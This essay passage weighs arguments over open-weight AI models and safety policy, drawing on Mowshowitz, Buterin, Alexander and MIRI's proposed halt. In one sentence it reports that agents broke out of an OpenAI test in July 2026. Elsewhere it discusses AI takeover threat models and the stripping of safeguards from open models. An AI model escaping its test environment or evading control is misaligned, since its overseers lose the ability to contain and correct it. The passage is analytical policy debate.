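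A government could still limit the use of a model that people had already downloaded. In *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz quoted a poster called Gabriel, who argued that if hosting such a model were illegal, all companies and almost all individuals would stop. Mowshowitz agreed that the effect would be large, but thought that determined people would continue, and that a sufficiently capable model that ignored the law might too. He did not want to restrict R1 this way.

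The technical part of this argument is sound, and supporters of open weights rarely deny that people can remove safeguards. They can reply that defenders will have the same models as attackers. Mowshowitz answers that this works only if defence is not much harder than attack and the defenders have a clear lead, use it and never lose it. Nobody knows yet how often those conditions will hold. They probably hold for most uses of today's open models, which is why many people who accept his argument still use them.

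Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, goes further and thinks nobody can consistently support open weights while expecting human-level AI. Teortaxes, who expects AI to make many people unemployable, seems to be a counterexample. Mowshowitz thought Roon was overstating the point, because a person can support open weights up to some level of capability and expect AI to go beyond it. He did think that nobody can consistently care about humanity and also want to release human-level AI itself.

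### Who would end up with the power?

The argument about the effects of safety policy doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and other critics have made it more fully than Teortaxes. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a post on the forum The Motte, reprints two versions from 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. He feared that an international consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would become a small world government.

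The other version comes from a group of self-described AI optimists, including the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They argued that AI had proved much easier to control than many people had feared, so the remaining question was who would control it. They thought centralising AI research in the name of safety would increase inequality and threaten civil liberties while doing little to stop determined wrongdoers.

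Spreading AI widely is a sensible protection if developers can reliably make AI do what its owner wants, because the owner is then the main danger. If they can't, a thousand owners of uncontrollable systems are no safer than one. The optimists' premise that developers can control AI looks weaker than it did in 2023, because agents broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026. Their political conclusion that AI should be spread widely therefore looks weaker too.

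Buterin's argument is harder to answer, because he accepts that the risk may be real. In nine polls, he asked people to choose between a ten-year delay for everyone and a single group getting advanced AI ten years before the rest. A majority preferred the delay in every poll. The results are evidence against a monopoly, but MIRI is asking for something much closer to the delay, since the halt it proposes would bind American labs as well as Chinese ones.

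Somebody would have to enforce the halt, however. In his *Time* essay, Yudkowsky wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Buterin thought that only a world government could stop every small group with a few chips and laptops. MIRI's plan targets big data centres, which are much easier to find, but if training keeps getting cheaper, the controls will have to reach smaller and smaller groups. MIRI's staff may not want power for themselves, but their plan requires states to have a great deal of it.

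Mowshowitz replies to this in *AI #179 Part 2*. He expects that if companies release the weights of dangerous models, governments will either lose control or keep it by monitoring everyone who might misuse them. People would be freer, he argues, if the companies kept the weights private. This is a fair point about models that really are that dangerous, but applied before such models exist, it would justify giving up a freedom to protect a larger one that was not at risk.

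He also answers the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. He says the usual safety proposals put extra costs only on the leading companies. The AI Kill Switch Act fits this description. It applies only to large companies, and it exempts open weights because nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Supporters of open weights reasonably worry that Congress might later remove the exemption. Removing it would amount to a ban, because nobody releasing open weights could comply with the rule.

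Palladium's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes the movement as not very good at holding on to power. Its members gave up the name "AI safety" when outsiders began to use it, rather than fight over it in public, and then lost "AI alignment" the same way. "AI Doomers" is their opponents' name for them. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay thought it misunderstood why people want to slow AI down, saying that most of those the commenter knew wanted time for technical work on alignment, not for building institutions. The commenter may be right about their aims, but this doesn't answer Buterin, because a delay for research needs enforcing as much as any other.

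Even a proven motive would not make the doom case false, just as people who profit from selling smoke alarms are still right that houses burn down. Rationalists don't always apply this rule to their opponents. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies and organisations signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Mowshowitz replied that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that the signers wanted cheap models from other people while keeping their own products closed. This is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't refute them. He also gave a better answer by quoting Amodei, who said the letter was wrong to assert that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

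### Where rationalists disagree

Some supporters of the letter suspected rationalists and effective altruists of leading the campaign against open weights. Scott Alexander replied in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral, that he knew of none that made the issue central, and that he was neutral himself. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights unviable, but regarded this as collateral damage.

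Anthropic was the most notable company that didn't sign. According to Amodei, it has never asked for a ban on open weights and wants the same mandatory safety tests for open and closed models. Mowshowitz called this entirely reasonable. Alexander found its position ambiguous, because Anthropic supported open models without dangerous capabilities while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

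Alexander agrees with Mowshowitz that people can retrain an open model to do harm, but he would wait for the harm to happen before demanding a ban. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as deadly before making it a thousand times as deadly, and expects a government to panic and ban open weights after the first few deaths. He thinks safety advocates would waste their political influence by demanding a ban now, and should save it for the danger of a superintelligence taking over, since a clever enough AI would give no warning.

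A ban after the first attack would not recall the model the attackers had used. This matters less if progress is gradual, because that model would be only slightly too dangerous, and more if progress is fast. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare that perhaps nobody would attempt it during the short period when AI makes it only a little easier. He thinks hacking would alert people first.

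Alexander is also less worried than Mowshowitz about an open model taking over the world. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years, so if companies learn to align them, they will have that long to prepare for each new danger. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to align AI yet, but argues that open weights therefore aren't undermining an existing solution.

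Alexander takes the worry about power seriously. He writes that if AI becomes the basis of the economy, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He doubts that open weights can last, but thinks their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong. His view of what governments should do about open models this year is therefore closer to Teortaxes's than to Mowshowitz's.
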